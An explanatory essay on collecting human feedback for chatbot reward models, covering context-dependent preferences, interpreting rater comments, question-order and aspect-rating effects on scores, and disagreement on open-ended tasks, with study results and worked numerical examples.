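Suppose a child asks the question and the simple answer is 2 points better. If the user is correctly identified as a child, the reward model predicts that the simple answer is 1.5 points better. If the user is misidentified as a student, it predicts that the simple answer is 1 point worse. The error is then 3 points, of which 2.5 come from the misidentification and 0.5 comes from mispredicting what children like, and better preference data would fix only the 0.5.

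To test whether reward models use context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. A reward model that ignores the context can do no better than chance on these examples. In one, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for facts about nutrition and history, and the other for the economic effects on the food industry.

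| Agreement with the correct preference | No context | With context | With context, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reversals | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| RewardBench | 81.8% | 83.3% | 87.1% |

The gains are largest in the first two datasets, where the preference can't be predicted without the context. They are smaller for RewardBench, where most of the better answers are apparently better in any context. The reversals also make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers designed them to have a clear answer once the context is known, and real users seldom explain their situation that clearly.

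Pitis and colleagues report that as few as 16 to 32 expressed preferences are enough to infer well a context such as a user profile. If this works for real users, a developer could recover some context without asking for it. But the profile would describe a person's lasting tastes and miss temporary circumstances, such as being in a hurry today.

### Reading a comment

Free text can supply the missing context. In the driving experiment, after people had watched a video, Dandekar and colleagues asked them which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 then rated each reply from 1 to 10 for how safe it made the car sound, and replies from people who had seen the crashes scored lower. The comparisons alone could not have shown whether a rater who favoured caution disliked speed in general or distrusted this car. A developer should respond differently in each case, because a better car would change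 the rater's preference only if she distrusted this one.

Even so, the researchers reduced each comment to one number, and another reader might have scored it differently. The same word can also mean different things from different raters. Suppose one rater writes "fine" under 60% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, while a more enthusiastic rater writes it under 10% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. If good and bad answers are equally common, an answer marked "fine" has a 67% chance of being good if the first rater wrote it and a 17% chance if the second did. Strict and lenient raters cause the same problem on rating scales, but a developer can subtract each rater's average from their scores and can't do this with words.

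A comment may also refer to something that the learner can't see. "Less of that" is useful only if the learner knows what "that" was. In the robot game by Sumers and colleagues, chat helped only when the teacher could see what the learner saw. So a shared record of the situation can make open answers easier to interpret without restricting what people write.

Writing a comment first can also affect a rating. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, asked people to rate services either before or after writing a review. People who rated first gave good services higher scores and bad services lower scores than people who wrote first. In the simple rating formula, writing first reduced b, the stretch of the scale. The researchers think a quick rating relies more on feeling, while writing a review makes people recall and weigh details.

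They found the same pattern in about 7.7 million reviews from Yelp and Letterboxd. Ratings cluster at the extremes on Yelp, where users rate first, and closer to the middle on Letterboxd, where they write first. This adds little to the experiments, because Yelp users mostly review local businesses and Letterboxd users review films, which could also explain the difference. For chatbot feedback, it helps to keep the order the same for all raters or at least to record it. Otherwise, a developer who adds a comment box above the rating scale may mistake the milder scores for a change in the chatbot.

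### Tasks with many good answers

For an open task, people can disagree even if they share a criterion and answer on the same scale. The largest collection of such judgments comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 50 open-ended requests to chatbots and collected both ratings and comparisons:

| | Items per request | People per item | Total judgments |
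|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 15 answers | 25 | 18,750 |
| Comparisons, with weak or strong preferences | 10 pairs | 25 | 12,500 |

Most datasets have only a few judgments per item, so it is hard to tell whether raters differ in taste or one of them was careless. With 25 judgments per item, the researchers could measure how widely the judgments spread. They used entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 2.32 if the ratings divide equally among five points. If 20 people give a 4 and five give a 5, the entropy is 0.72.

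People often disagreed in both formats. For some pairs, their ratings were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Giving raters a reference item doesn't produce a consensus on which metaphor is best. The study can't show which format is more reliable, because the researchers didn't compare them on this.

For both ratings and comparisons, AI judges and reward models matched the average human judgment less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Part of the drop is automatic, since the correlation between two sets of scores falls when the items differ less. But Jiang and colleagues are right that a reward model which gives two equally good answers different scores can distort training, because the chatbot will learn to favour one of them.

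Switching formats wouldn't solve this. Suppose 60% of people prefer "time is a river" to "time is a weaver". A Bradley–Terry model scores the river metaphor 0.41 points higher, and a chatbot that maximizes its reward will use that metaphor every time. It will do the same if people rate the metaphors 4.2 and 4.1 on average. Ratings do show that people like both metaphors, which a comparison can't, but the developer has to use that information.

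Chatbots already offer little variety. In one study, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers fell into two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from the same model were usually very similar, and different models sometimes produced the same phrases word for word. The study doesn't establish whether human feedback caused this.

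Similarity between answers limits what a reward model can learn from comparisons. If both answers in a pair describe time as a river, the rater can only say which version she prefers. She may then choose by small details of wording, as voters in Chatbot Arena seem to do with near-copies, and the reward model learns nothing about metaphors that no chatbot wrote. A comment or a demonstration lets her propose a different metaphor. Measures of agreement do not capture this advantage of open formats.

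### When extra questions change the rating

When an open criterion causes trouble, researchers can ask about specific qualities instead. This worked well for the business experts who checked answers against a list of requirements. But specific questions can add a context effect of their own. *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations* (Mehr and Simmons, 2024) found such an effect in ten preregistered experiments. Some people gave an experience only an overall rating, while others also rated aspects of it, such as a restaurant's food, service, ambience and value. The overall question usually came first on the page, but people could see that the specific ones would follow.

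When the experience was poor, people who also rated its aspects gave it a higher overall rating:

| Experience | Overall rating alone | Overall rating with aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled meals and car rides (5 stars) | 2.69 | 2.85 |
| Gallery of mediocre paintings (5 stars) | 3.24 | 3.43 |
| Imagined restaurant visit (10 stars) | 2.70 | 3.43 |

Good experiences got about the same rating with or without the extra questions. In the first experiment, which used imagined restaurant visits, the questions raised the rating of poor visits by 0.30 stars. The rating of good visits rose by 0.06 stars, an increase that could be due to chance, so the gap between good and poor visits narrowed.

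One explanation is that rating the good aspects reminds people of them. Mehr and Simmons tested this by asking about only the good aspects or only the bad ones. Asking about the bad aspects raised the overall rating in all three experiments, while asking about the good aspects raised it in only one of three. They conclude that people want to be honest without being harsh. Someone who can give a restaurant's service one star feels less need to punish the restaurant again in the overall rating. The bad service then counts for less, which is a change of weights.

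In an experiment with about 1,500 people and imagined stays in rented homes, rating individual aspects of the stay raised the overall rating of poor stays by 0.18 stars, while writing a review lowered it by 0.25. The drop may not be real, because 8% of people quit when they had to write a review, compared with 2% of those who gave only an overall rating, and those who finished may have differed from those who quit. Still, there was no sign that open comments made people more generous.

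The aspect ratings left people less freedom than the comment box did, but they changed the overall rating in a consistent direction across restaurants, rented homes, flights and dentists. This fits poorly with the view that context affects feedback more when the format is more open.

They also made the overall rating less informative. In the last experiment, people who had rated the aspects were no more willing than the others to return to the restaurant or recommend it, even though they gave higher ratings. The correlation between the overall rating and this willingness was 0.67 when people gave only an overall rating and 0.56 when they also rated the aspects. Asking for aspect ratings therefore leaves a company with less information if it looks only at the overall rating, though it may still learn more if it reads them all.

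Nobody has tested whether this happens when people rate chatbots. Raters may feel less need to be kind to a chatbot than to a restaurant, and professional raters have instructions to follow. But many datasets ask for an overall score alongside scores for accuracy, clarity and other qualities, and developers often train on the overall score. They could easily check for the effect by asking a random half of the raters for only the overall score.
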